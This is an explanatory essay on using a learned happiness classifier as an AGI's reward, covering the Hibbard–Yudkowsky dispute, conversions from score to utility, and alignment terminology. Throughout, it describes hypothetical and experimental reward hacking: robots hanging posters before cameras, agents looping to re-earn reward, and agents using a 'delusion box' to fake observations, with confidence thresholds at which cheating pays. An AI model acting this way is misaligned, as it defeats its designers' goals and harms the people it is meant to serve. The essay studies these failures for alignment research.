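# Using a learned classifier as the reward or utility function of an AGI

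## The proposal, the objection and the terms of the dispute

A classifier is a learned function that takes an input, such as a few frames of video, and returns the probability that the input belongs to some category. To make one for the category "this person is happy", engineers collect clips, ask people to label each one happy or not happy, and adjust a neural network until its outputs match the labels. The probability it returns for a clip, say 0.97 for a clip of a laughing woman, is the clip's score. The classifier's concept boundary is the line that separates all the possible clips it would classify as happy from those it wouldn't.

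Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with the breadth of human intellectual ability, or more. People often picture it as an agent whose goal is given by either a reward, which is a number the agent receives at each step, or a utility function, which ranks whole outcomes. Nobody knows how to write human happiness as a formula of either kind, but people can recognise happiness without defining it, so a classifier seems to offer a way round the problem. A network could learn from people's labels, and the AGI could then maximise the network's score. Researchers have argued since the early 2000s about whether this would work. Some doubt that a network would learn the right concept, and others doubt that anyone knows how to make a separate and far more capable machine pursue the concept once a network has learned it.

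### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley faces

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison started the argument with a proposal in a magazine column that summarised a book he was drafting. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) considered Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics as a safeguard but rejected them because laws are ambiguous and take judgement to apply. He also worried that a superintelligent machine would look for loopholes in the laws that governed it. Learning machines already need values to reinforce their behaviour, so he proposed making them safe through the choice of those values. Designers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire this learned recognition into more complex machines as their innate values, so that human happiness reinforces whatever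 the machine has just done and unhappiness discourages it. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness, and these predictions would serve as values too.

Hibbard himself saw that a machine maximising a single number, such as average human happiness, might raise the average through the deaths of unhappy people. He proposed a mother's love as a better model, since a mother values each child and puts her energy where a child needs it. He did not express this model as a formula, and his critics mostly attacked the recogniser instead.

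The dispute began on a mailing list in May 2003. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a group working on the safety of future AI, objected that an AI could satisfy a goal of happiness in faces, voices and body language by giving people a euphoria drug or by making quintillions of tiny mannequins. He argued that the design would appear to work while the AI lacked the physical means to replace people. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that this described a stimulus-response loop and had nothing to do with intelligence. He argued that an intelligent mind uses a simulation of the world to predict the long-term effects of its behaviour, and would come to equate happiness with family life, food, shelter, freedom, friends and meaningful work. A baby, he wrote, starts with simple values about warmth, milk and smiles and develops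 a rich set of values about its mother. He added that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but it never occurred to him to drug her or to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

This answer is incomplete because a better model of the world can show a machine how to obtain smiles, but it doesn't change the function that scores them. If a mannequin scores as high as a person, a better model only helps the machine find an easier way to produce mannequins. The remark about Hibbard's wife is harder to dismiss. Simple signals shaped Hibbard as a child, but as an adult he does not want those signals for their own sake. Whether a machine reinforced by a classifier would develop the same way depends on how training forms goals, and neither man had evidence on that in 2003.

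In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In it he quoted the 2001 column and asked whether a powerful enough AI, hard-wired in this way, would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) raised three complaints in *Re: Two draft papers*. First, he had never said he would use neural networks like those in the story of a failed US Army experiment, which Yudkowsky told directly after quoting him. Second, he argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a system that recognised faces and voices more accurately than any living person, and that molecular pictures would certainly not fool it. Third, in a 2004 paper he had already replaced the fixed recogniser with one that keeps learning, reinforced by the agreement of the people it currently recognises. A second set of processes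 learns behaviour, reinforced by happiness as the recogniser currently defines it.

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, conceded none of this. He argued that the trouble in the Army story was general to supervised learning (learning from labelled examples), and that Hibbard had shown no algorithm free of it. A larger network would not help, since even one as big as a galaxy could have made the same mistake. The mistake looks foolish only when compared with the outcome the programmers wanted. An AI does not review its code and reject it if the result seems wrong; in Yudkowsky's phrase, "The AI *is* the code." While the AI is young it cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody can label one "not a smile". By the time it can make them, the vast number of tiny faces outweighs its programmers' frowns. He saw no relevant difference in the 2004 design.

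Hibbard's complaint about accuracy deserves a fuller answer than it received. Recognition has improved along with everything else, as it was reasonable to expect, but accuracy is always measured on a particular set of inputs. A recogniser that beats people on every existing photograph of a face has not been tested on objects that nobody has made yet, and a superintelligence could make them.

### Category boundaries

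Yudkowsky's August 2008 essay *Magical Categories* sets out the reasoning at length. He retells a story about an Army attempt to detect camouflaged tanks, warning that he never found its source and that it might not be true. Researchers have 200 photographs, half showing camouflaged tanks among trees and half showing only trees. They train a network on 100 of them, and it classifies the other 100 without error. When the Pentagon tries it on new photographs, it does no better than chance. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to detect the weather. Success on held-out examples therefore does not guarantee success on examples from a different source.

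Labels alone cannot determine which concept a classifier learns, because there are far too many possible concepts. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept here is any way of sorting all those images into positive and negative, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each yes-or-no label can at best halve the number of concepts remaining, so singling out one concept by labels alone would take 2^65,536 labels, one for every possible image. Real learners manage with far fewer because they favor some concepts over others before they see any data. This inductive bias determines how a learner classifies any input unlike the training data.

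In Yudkowsky's example, an AI trains on three smiles, labelled positive, and on some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. It must then classify a new smile, more frowns and cats, two galaxies, two nanofactories and two molecular smiley faces. One rule accepts only the four smiles, while another also accepts the two molecular faces. Both rules fit all the training labels. The AI's method of induction determines which rule it adopts, but the right rule is the one that matches what the people wanted. People find the second rule absurd because they unknowingly consult their wishes when they classify. Asked about art, the same people would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint.

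Some relevant considerations may be missing from the data altogether. Yudkowsky's example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with massive brain damage who breathed on her own but was kept alive by a feeding tube. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether ending her life support was murder, because nobody labelling them would have had reason to consider the question. He called the general error the fallacy of magical categories, in which a designer supposes that a few examples will convey all the functions he wants from a simple word such as "good" or "smile". He mocked the plan of training a network on good and not-good things with the line "Hook that up to an expected utility maximizer and you're done!"

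The essay also argues that Hibbard's proposal would fail even if the network learned its category without error, because the category is the wrong one to maximise. Suppose the AI's concept covers exactly the human expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. The AI would behave well while pleasing people was its only way to produce smiles, but with better technology it would wire human faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. According to the essay, the 2004 revision also fails, because it yields an AI that mass-produces things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms.

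### The question of 2022

Fourteen years later, neural networks could recognise faces and generate convincing new ones. Katja Grace used this example in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), a list of holes in the standard argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence. Writers on the subject often call human values fragile, meaning that a version with one component missing is worth little. Grace observed that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose does not look like a typical face, yet systems that learn to produce faces do not make that kind of error. She suggested that AI systems might learn values as well as they learn faces.

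When her post appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong in October 2022, the comments soon turned to Hibbard. A critic of Yudkowsky's position argued that the smiley-face exchange showed how hard people had once expected it to be for AI to learn such concepts. A defender replied that learning had never been the problem, since a superintelligence will of course know what people value but will not care. He cited Rob Bensinger's 2013 post *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. Bensinger granted that an AI clever enough to be dangerous is presumably clever enough to work out how to be safe, but argued that it will use that ability only if it already cares about safety. Programmers therefore have to make it care at the outset, while they can still control it, and cannot leave that job to an AI they have not yet made safe. In the *Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Hibbard argues that any machine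 intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn human values. Luke Muehlhauser agrees that it would have this ability but denies that the motivation to act on those values comes with it.

A third commenter found the slogan hard to reconcile with *Magical Categories*, where Yudkowsky had said the real problem was communicating category boundaries that no training data can fully mark out. On that account, the AI doesn't care about human values because it doesn't know what they are. The text supports this reading, and the defender admitted that the quotation was a good one. He added that the systems of 2022 handled fuzzy human concepts better than most people, probably including Yudkowsky, had expected. He still doubted that any system would understand goodness while people could still change its goals.

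The critic cleared up part of the confusion by separating two meanings of "learning human values". In Hibbard's plan, people train a recogniser before the AGI is capable and then install it as the AGI's goal. In the other sense, an AGI learns a model of human values by itself as part of its general knowledge of the world, which implies nothing about its goal. "It will know but not care" is a good reply to someone who relies on the second sense, but Hibbard was proposing the first.

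The essay had also dismissed the idea of creating a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves, and the commenters thought later results had undermined this example. One of them quoted DeepMind's results for its Go program AlphaGo. Its policy network, choosing moves without search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the day. A network can therefore learn more of a category than Yudkowsky allowed in 2008. But the rules of Go determine exactly who has won, and training on the outcomes of games keeps correcting the network. No comparable rules determine what counts as happiness, and the classifier is itself supposed to provide that standard.

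The critic asked whether Hibbard's approach would learn a concept of happiness robust enough to be the reward or utility function of an AGI. The defender said no and gave three reasons that are easy to confuse with one another.

- **The concept comes out badly learned.** A weak system has an incoherent idea of happiness. A strong one, in training to reduce its prediction error, might become able to seize resources for that purpose before it understood happiness, because people have no coherent account of happiness to teach it.
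- **Nobody can aim an AI at the concept.** Suppose the classifier over video frames exists. What does one then concretely do with it, so that a *separate* AI really optimises for the concept boundary underneath?
- **The network learns "looks happy to humans".** Labels record what labellers thought, mistakes included, and a network can cut its error further by predicting the labellers than by tracking happiness.

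Fixing one of these failures can leave the others in place or make them worse. An excellent concept is useless to someone who cannot make an agent pursue it. And if a classifier has learned only what happiness looks like, it does more damage when the agent is perfectly directed at its target, because a capable agent then works to produce the appearance of happiness.

The critic did not defend Hibbard's plan either, but he rejected the second reason. He wrote that if engineers can train a network to hold a very crisp and clear concept of a goal, having an AI optimise for it is straightforward, because a classifier is not very different from a utility function. Both turn a complicated input into something like a number. He would also have applied the function to predicted future states of the world instead of video frames. He allowed that long-term robustness might be a separate issue, but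 assumed that "very crisp" mostly covered it.

The critic's argument depends on what "crisp" means in that assumption. If it means that the concept gives the right answer on every input an optimiser could find or make, the critic is largely right and only engineering remains, though nobody has produced such a network. If it means accurate on inputs like those in training, such networks are common, but his conclusion no longer follows. Another participant in the thread argued more generally that a function that has to withstand heavy optimisation is much harder to build than one that works on its training distribution. He and the critic also disagreed about whether a network that generates typical faces is a fair analogy for a function that an agent maximises. Even a function that is crisp in the first sense does not guarantee that an agent trained with it will adopt it as a goal, as the defender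 also insisted. His example was a machine meant to maximise diamond, where everyone knows what diamond is and the difficulty is getting the machine to pursue it.

### The terms, and the chain from frames to behaviour

The following example introduces the remaining terms. A woman lives with a household robot whose camera takes one frame a minute, and the classifier for "this person is happy" scores each frame.

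A score is a **reward** if the designers give it to the robot as it arrives. The **return** is the sum of rewards over time, so an hour of 60 scores averaging 0.8 gives a return of 48. A **utility function** applies to whole outcomes or histories, and to gambles over them. It could rank one hour above another because the robot told the woman the truth, for instance, even though no single frame contains that fact. An agent with a utility function maximises expected utility, so it would choose a guaranteed utility of 0.6 over an even chance of 1 or 0, which has an expected utility of 0.5. A **reward model** is a network that engineers have trained on human judgements, often about which of two results is better. They use its score as the reward.

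An **optimiser** is any process that picks actions, plans or policies because they get a high score. A **policy** is the learned rule by which the robot chooses its actions, and training optimises it by making actions that preceded high reward more likely. A **planner** optimises at the moment of acting, using a **world model**, which is a learned model that predicts what will follow from an action. The robot predicts the frames that would result from making tea, telling a joke and leaving the room, scores each prediction and does whatever scores best. Hibbard's column contains both arrangements, since he wanted happiness to reinforce behaviour and predictions of happiness to serve as values.

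If the robot hangs a poster of a laughing woman in front of its camera, the classifier returns 0.99 although nobody is any happier. The poster is an **exploit**, an input or plan that scores high but lacks what the score was meant to detect. Early in training, better tea may well raise both the score and the real woman's happiness. **Overoptimisation** is the later stage, when further optimisation still raises the score but lowers her happiness.

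For the robot to do what its designers intended, two kinds of match must hold. **Outer alignment** is the match between the objective a system is trained or built to maximise and what its designers want. The poster is a failure of outer alignment, because the objective itself prefers the poster. **Inner alignment** is the match between the objective used in training and the goal the trained system pursues. Even with an error-free classifier, training might leave the robot with the goal of keeping the woman in the armchair, because she was usually there when the reward was high during training. The defender's first and third reasons concern outer alignment. His second concerns inner alignment and the more basic question of what anyone would physically connect to what.

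The connections form a chain:

frames → score → quantity to maximise → optimiser → behaviour

The classifier gives each camera frame a score. Someone must then choose a quantity to maximise, such as the sum of the scores over an hour, the score at the end of the hour, or the share of frames that score above 0.5. Each choice rewards different behaviour, even with the same classifier. An optimiser searches for behaviour that makes the chosen quantity large, and the robot acts on the result. The robot's actions change what the camera records next, so it can change its own score by moving things in the room.

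## From a label to a quantity that can be maximised

When the household robot's classifier returns 0.97 for a frame, the number measures confidence that the frame belongs to the category "happy". The people who labelled the training clips answered only yes or no, so their labels didn't teach the network how happy anyone was. A faint smile in good light may score 0.99, while a woman crying with joy at her daughter's wedding scores 0.6 because some labellers would think she was sad. A utility function instead has to express how much better one whole future is than another.

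### Labels as binned numbers

The critic in the 2022 LessWrong discussion argued that this gap was small because a variable with k categories is only a number of log k bits cut into bins (256 categories make an 8-bit number).

A classifier can produce the type of output that a utility function needs. Suppose designers could rate whole futures from 0 to 100 and divide that range into 256 bins. A network that picked the correct bin for every future would be a utility function with a small rounding error. Even a two-way classifier returns a probability, which is a real number that an optimiser can maximise.

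But the argument assumes that the categories are bins of the quantity the designers care about. "Cat", "boat" and "car" have no order. Labels such as miserable, unhappy, neutral, content and delighted have an order, but somebody has to choose the distances between them, and the robot's decisions can depend on that choice. If the labels count as 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, a guarantee of "content" is worth as much as an even chance of "neutral" or "delighted". If "delighted" counts as 10 instead, the gamble is worth 6 and the robot should take it. If "delighted" counts as 3.2, the gamble is worth 2.6 and the robot should refuse.

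These distances matter because an agent acts under uncertainty. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms, each outcome can be given a number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states the theorem for gambles over trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy note in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) that two utility functions express the same preferences over gambles only if one can be obtained by multiplying the other by a positive constant and adding a constant.

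Taking the logarithm of the classifier's probability keeps single frames in the same order but can change which action a robot chooses. Suppose one action always leads to a frame that scores 0.5, and another leads with equal chances to a frame that scores 0.9 or one that scores 0.2. A robot that maximises the average probability will gamble, since the gamble averages 0.55, but one that maximises the average logarithm will take the certain action, which averages -0.69 against the gamble's -0.86.

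The classifier's probability can be used directly as utility if the designers care only whether the woman is happy at one moment, count yes as 1 and no as 0, and have a classifier whose probabilities are accurate. The expected utility of an action is then exactly the expected probability. This case is narrow because happiness comes in degrees and lasts for some time, and people want other things as well. Combining these things into a single number requires a rate of exchange between them, which a happiness classifier does not provide. For example, it does not specify how many lies a rise of 0.01 in the score would justify. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also points out that a scalar reward cannot encode goals that people regard as incommensurable.

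Designers must also choose how utility depends on a whole history. The theorem allows any function, whereas the return is a sum of separate rewards. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that a plain sum suffices only if the preferences also satisfy an additivity axiom, and *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that for some tasks no reward based only on the current state and action can express what the designers want. For example, designers might accept a robot that always serves tea or one that always serves coffee, but not one that switches between them. If the robot's state contains no record of what it served before, any reward that makes both drinks equally good in every state makes switching equally good too.

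### Four conversions over ten frames

Write p(e|s) for the probability that the event e, "this person is happy", holds in the state s that a frame shows. Engineers commonly turn it into something to maximise in one of four ways:

- add up the probabilities p(e|s) over all frames;
- add up their logarithms, log p(e|s);
- count the frames in which p(e|s) exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5;
- take p(e|s) in the final frame and ignore the rest.

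Suppose the robot is choosing between two plans that each last ten frames. Under plan A, every frame scores 0.9. Under plan B, nine frames score 0.999 and one frame, other than the last, scores 0.05. The table uses natural logarithms and adds two variants.

| Quantity to maximise | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of probabilities | 9.00 | 9.04 | B |
| Probability in the final frame | 0.90 | 0.999 | B |
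| Sum of logarithms | -1.05 | -3.00 | A |
| Frames above 0.5 | 10 | 9 | A |
| Frames above 0.95 | 0 | 9 | B |
| Sum of log-odds, log p/(1-p) | 22.0 | 59.2 | B |

Plan B scores higher on the sum of probabilities, because it gains 0.099 in each of nine frames, or 0.89 in all, and loses 0.85 in the bad frame. It scores lower on the sum of logarithms, because it gains only 0.94 in the nine good frames and loses 2.89 in the bad one. If the plans are ranked by how many frames exceed a threshold, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 reverses the ranking. Plan B wins by a wide margin on the sum of log-odds, which are usually the network's raw output before conversion to a probability, because log-odds rise steeply as the probability approaches 1.

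The classifier's score cannot show which ranking is correct, because the bad frame scores 0.05 whether the robot frightened the woman or she only turned her face away from the camera. Most people would choose plan A in the first case, but plan B may well be better in the second.

In robotics, a standard choice of reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability. In *SERL*, a software package for training robots, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) define the reward as log p(e|s), where e is successful completion of the task. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) find this form particularly convenient, partly because log-probabilities often rise smoothly as the robot approaches its goal. When a robot far from its goal raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.01, the probability grows by only 0.009 but its natural logarithm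 grows by 2.3, which gives the robot a clear signal that it is moving the right way.

The same steepness causes problems when the goal is a lasting condition such as happiness. The logarithm of a probability is at most 0 but has no lower limit. Over an hour, 60 frames with a probability of 0.9 each add up to -6.3, while a single frame with a probability of 0.0001, perhaps because a sleeve covered the lens, contributes -9.2. A robot that maximises the sum would accept a slightly worse hour to avoid one such frame.

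### The case for the logarithm

The logarithm also has a theoretical justification, known as control as inference, which treats choosing actions as a problem in probability. Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) gives each step a yes-or-no variable for whether it is "optimal" and sets the probability of "yes" to the exponential of the reward. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (VICE; Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) replaces "optimal" with an event that people can recognise, such as a block resting on its target, and inverts the equation, so that the reward is the logarithm of the event's probability.

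The derivation starts from the assumption that the designers want the event at every one of T steps. If the event's occurrence at one step is independent of its occurrence at the others, once the states and actions are known, the probability of success throughout is the product of the T separate probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a trajectory given success throughout is then

p(trajectory | e at every step) ∝ p(trajectory) × p(e|s₁) × p(e|s₂) × … × p(e|s_T)

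= p(trajectory) × exp[log p(e|s₁) + log p(e|s₂) + … + log p(e|s_T)]

Here p(trajectory) is the probability of the trajectory if the robot acted at random. When each action has only one possible outcome, this factor is the same for all possible trajectories, so the most probable trajectory given success in every frame is the one with the largest sum of logarithms. In the ten-frame example, the products are 0.35 for plan A and 0.05 for plan B. If both plans were equally probable initially, success in all ten frames makes plan A about seven times as probable as plan B.

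The result assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate in the states the robot actually reaches, and that the frames are independent in the sense just given. Real frames often are not independent. If all ten frames of plan A score 0.9 because the same dim lamp leaves the same doubt about the woman's expression, the chance that she is happy throughout is closer to 0.9 than to 0.35. The derivation also differs from ordinary maximisation, which would always select the best plan. The robot picks trajectories in proportion to their probability, so it would still choose plan B about one time in eight. Levine recovers ordinary maximisation in the limit as rewards become infinitely large.

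When the outcomes of actions depend on chance, exact inference treats them as though luck would favour success, and Levine warns that this produces risk-seeking behaviour. The usual correction, which Fu and colleagues also adopt, holds the environment's probabilities fixed and lets only the policy vary. In the earlier choice between a certain 0.5 and an even chance of 0.9 or 0.2, the gamble scores higher under exact inference, at 0.55 against 0.5. The corrected method uses average logarithms, and the certain action scores higher, at -0.69 against -0.86. This correction is an improvement if the reward itself is what matters, but it makes the robot too cautious if the designers want the greatest chance that the woman is happy, because 0.55 is better than 0.5.

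*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) raises a separate objection about what the agent has yet to learn. In its example, one action always gives a reward of 1, another gives either 2 every time or -2 every time, and many others give slightly less than 1. A sensible agent with enough tries ahead of it tests the unknown action once to learn which reward it gives. An agent built on the inference framework hardly ever tests it, because its average reward is 0 and the framework treats the many safe actions as far more probable. The framework's "probability that an action is optimal" therefore need not match the probability that a well-informed gambler would assign.

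A more basic limit is that the derivation fits any bounded reward, because, as Fu and colleagues observe, such a reward can be shifted so that its maximum is 0 and then treated as the logarithm of some event's probability. The framework shows that log p is the right quantity for a designer who has chosen to aim for the event at every step, but since the same derivation fits other rewards equally well, it cannot show that log p is the right measure of happiness.

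Fu and colleagues make that choice explicit by offering three queries. ALL asks for the event at every step and leads to the sum of logarithms. AT asks for it at one set time, which gives the final-frame conversion if the time is the last step. ANY asks for it at least once, and at each step it combines the probability that the event happens now with the probability that it happens later if it doesn't happen now:

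Q = log[p(e now) + p(not e now) × p(e later)]

Under ANY, the ten-frame plans are practically equal, because the chance that the woman is never happy is one in ten billion with plan A and far smaller with plan B. In one of the paper's tests, a simulated arm had to throw a block to a target. The block's average distance from the target was about the same under both queries (0.61 for ANY, 0.59 for ALL), but its closest approach was 0.25 under ANY and 0.36 under ALL. The spread across five runs was about 0.2 for each, so the difference in accuracy is only suggestive.

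### Conditions that last and changes that repeat

Fu and colleagues use "event" for anything that is true or false at a step, including a lasting condition such as balance on a unicycle. Whether a designer rewards a condition or a change matters a great deal. A robot rewarded for the condition "the woman is happy" receives reward in every frame where she is happy. If the reward is instead for the change "the woman becomes happy", the robot can earn it repeatedly by ending her happiness and then restoring it.

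Suppose the robot earns one point whenever the score rises past 0.5. The woman starts out unhappy. If the robot cheers her up in the first frame and she stays happy for all ten, it earns one point. If it hides her glasses in every second frame and gives them back in the next, her score rises past 0.5 five times and it earns five points. A reward of one point per happy frame would instead give ten points for the lasting happiness and five for repeatedly hiding and returning the glasses.

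The standard textbook example is a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for picking up dirt, so it dumps dirt on the floor to pick it up again. Marklund and colleagues collect cases from actual experiments. A simulated cyclist rewarded for moving closer to its goal learned to circle it at varying distances without arriving. In a boat-racing game that rewarded hitting targets along the course, the agent drove in circles through the same targets and never finished the lap.

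A designer can stop such loops by penalising the reverse change. If every fall below 0.5 subtracts a point, the trick with the glasses gains five points and loses five. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell used this idea in 1999 to give agents extra rewards for progress without changing which policies are best. The extra reward for each step is the value of a chosen function after the step minus its value before, so the extra rewards around a closed loop add up to zero. But if these differences make up the whole reward, they add up to the last value minus the first, which takes the designer back to the final-frame conversion and ignores everything in between.

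The ANY query also prevents loops, because it counts the event only once. It suits a task such as putting a book on a shelf but is a poor fit for happiness, because a robot that had made the woman happy at breakfast would have no reason to do anything more that day.

### Present worth and expected future

A reward for a lasting condition can also go wrong if the labels mix what a moment is worth with what the labeller expects to follow. For example, a labeller might see the woman making up the guest room and mark the frame "happy" because he knows that her daughter arrives tomorrow, although the woman dislikes making beds.

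Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a model of such judgements. They consider a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure on a grid, where each step costs 1. A two-step path towards the treasure has cost more than a one-step path away from it, yet most people would prefer the longer path because it makes progress. Someone who believed that the grid wraps round, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, might prefer the shorter one. In the model, a person scores a path by the rewards along it plus the value V of the state where it ends:

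score = r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + V(s_T)

Value here means the reward the person expects from that state onwards. A chess player may favour positions in which he has captured the queen, although he cares only about winning. This account of how people judge is plausible, but it is not a direct measurement. As evidence, Marklund and Van Roy cite earlier experiments in which human comparisons produced reward functions that gave reward in anticipation of success. If a classifier is trained on single frames, each path consists of one state and has no earlier rewards to add, so its score under the formula is V alone.

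An agent that maximises value as though it were reward can do very badly. Marklund and colleagues prove this with an example that has three states, which can stand for three kinds of day in the woman's life. An ordinary day is worth 0, a day spent preparing for the visit is worth -1, and a day with her daughter is worth 20. On each ordinary day the robot can try to arrange a visit, with a 1 in 15 chance that preparations begin the next day. It can then let the visit go ahead or keep the woman preparing. After the visit, ordinary days return.

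The best policy always moves towards the next visit. A full cycle takes on average 15 ordinary days, one day of preparation and one of visiting, so the woman gets 19 points in 17 days, or 1.12 a day. Relative to an ordinary day, a preparation day has a value of 16.8, nearly all of it from the visit that will follow, and a visiting day has a value of 18.9. If the designers use these values as rewards, the robot receives an average of 2.1 a day for the full cycle and 16.8 a day for endless preparation. The robot therefore never lets the daughter arrive, and the woman's real average falls to -1, the lowest any policy can produce.

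A small admixture of value is enough. With these numbers, a score made of 87% true reward and 13% value already makes endless preparation the robot's best choice. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed share of value, however small, the outcome is the worst possible once the large reward is large enough and rare enough. They also show that when people compare single steps from the same state and judge them by the formula above, the usual method of learning a reward from comparisons recovers the value function in place of the reward. (How such methods learn a scale from comparisons belongs with reward models.)

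The theorem about small shares covers only this three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their exact definition of the mixture is probably too strict for real settings. They expect the same problem wherever the best states are hard to revisit and some unrewarding state on the way is easy to stay in. Their clearest practical example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung.

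Judgements that look ahead do not always have this effect. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) assumes that people judge how much worse each action is than the best one available, which is called the advantage. The best action in any state then scores 0 and every other action scores less, so an agent that maximises the sum of these scores still behaves optimally. In the example of the visit, one more day of preparation would score -2.1 and letting the daughter arrive would score 0. This guarantee requires exact advantages. If the learned scores contain errors, the best action in some state may score above 0, and an agent can again accumulate reward indefinitely by looping through that state.

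People who label single frames are not comparing actions, so their labels are unlikely to express advantage. Marklund and Van Roy instead fit the reward and the value as two separate functions. They prove that, under their axioms, this recovers the person's goals even if the person is wrong about how the environment works. But the method needs choices between paths of more than one state, because it cannot separate reward from value using labels on isolated frames.

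## What the classifier sees: camera frames or the world

Every conversion from score to utility starts from p(e|s), the probability that the woman is happy in the state s. But the household robot's classifier never receives s. It receives a frame, which depends on the woman, the light, the lens and anything that hangs between her and the camera. If O stands for the camera, which turns a state into a frame, and C for the classifier, the score of a state is

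C(O(s))

A classifier that scores camera frames gives the same score to any two states of the world that produce the same frame, such as a laughing woman and a good enough poster of a laughing woman.

An **observation-based utility function** ranks histories by what the agent's sensors record. The robot has this kind if it maximises C(o₁) + C(o₂) + … + C(o_T), where C(o) is the classifier's output for camera frame o. A **utility function over world states** ranks histories by what happens in the room. One example is H(s₁) + H(s₂) + … + H(s_T), where H(s) is 1 if the woman is happy in state s and 0 if she isn't. The designers want the sum of H to be large, but a robot that uses the classifier as its utility function maximises the sum of C.

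Suppose an hour of tea and conversation keeps the woman happy for 45 minutes and yields 60 frames with an average score of 0.8, or 48 in total. Hanging the poster takes two minutes, during which the frames score 0.3, and the other 58 frames score 0.99, for a total of 58. The woman, left alone, is happy for only ten minutes. The sum of C is therefore higher for the poster, by 58 to 48, while the sum of H is higher for the tea, by 45 to 10. The sum of C neither penalises real happiness nor ranks it above a picture, so the robot produces whichever is easier.

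The same ambiguity can arise when a person first shows an AI its goal. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, a page on a wiki about AI alignment, describes a programmer who holds a picture of a pink car in front of a webcam and says "do this". The AI has only the pixels, so it could aim for more pink pixels, more pictures from the programmer, or a world where people photograph cars.

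### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied the problem for idealised agents that compare all possible plans. They gave each agent a device that can change an observation before the agent receives it. The agent's action then has two parts, an ordinary action and a program d for the device. If the world produces the observation oᵉ, the agent receives

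o = d(oᵉ)

Ring and Orseau call the device a delusion box. It stands for any means by which an agent controls its own inputs, so the poster is a simple example. They asked which of four kinds of agent would use a delusion box.

A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the agent's confidence that the box exists and r the average reward it expects from honest work. Using the box is worth at least P. Honest work is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes that it earns the maximum if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. If honest work earns 0.8, that threshold is 0.83, and exploration can raise the agent's confidence above it.

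A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that value. If it can fake those observations in one step but needs four steps to reach the goal, faking is the better choice once the agent is more than 1/8 confident that the fake will work. This threshold falls as the real task takes longer, to 1/512 for a task of ten steps.

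An agent that seeks correct predictions also uses the box, because it can feed itself a sequence it already knows. An agent that seeks knowledge is the only one that mostly leaves the box alone, since it can't learn anything about the outside world from it. Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments, not full proofs. The results concern what an objective favours and don't establish that a trained network would discover how to use the box this way.

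The robot is more like the goal-seeking agent than the reinforcement-learning agent. The reinforcement-learning agent can replace its reward and keep the rest of its observation, but a robot that scores its own camera frames has to replace the frames to cheat. It can then no longer see the room, which gives it some reason not to cheat. The robot loses that reason if the classifier has a separate camera, because it can cover that camera with a poster and still see the room through its own.

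### Utility on the agent's model

Hibbard, whose 2001 proposal started the dispute, replied that an agent's utility should depend on what it infers about the world. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011), he used his own dogs as an example. They were out of sight, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy. He cared about the dogs in his mental model, which his observations kept accurate. A film on television would change what he saw without changing what he believed about the real world.

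His method has two steps. The agent first finds the model q that best explains its history h of actions and observations. It then considers every hidden history z that could have occurred according to q, and averages their utilities:

u(h) = sum over z of P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Because the robot's history includes hanging the poster, a decent model would attribute the smile in the frame to the poster and might give a probability of only 0.1 that the woman behind it is happy. If u_q is 1 when she is happy and 0 otherwise, the utility is 0.1, even though the frame scores 0.99.

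Hibbard proved that this works in a small example. The environment has three true-or-false variables. The agent's sensors show two of them, and its utility is 1 at every step where its action matches the third. The third always takes the value that one of the visible variables had a step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching can match it every time. One of the visible variables departs from its usual pattern in 1% of steps. If the agent switched on its delusion box, it would miss these changes and its accuracy would drift towards 50%, so it leaves the box off.

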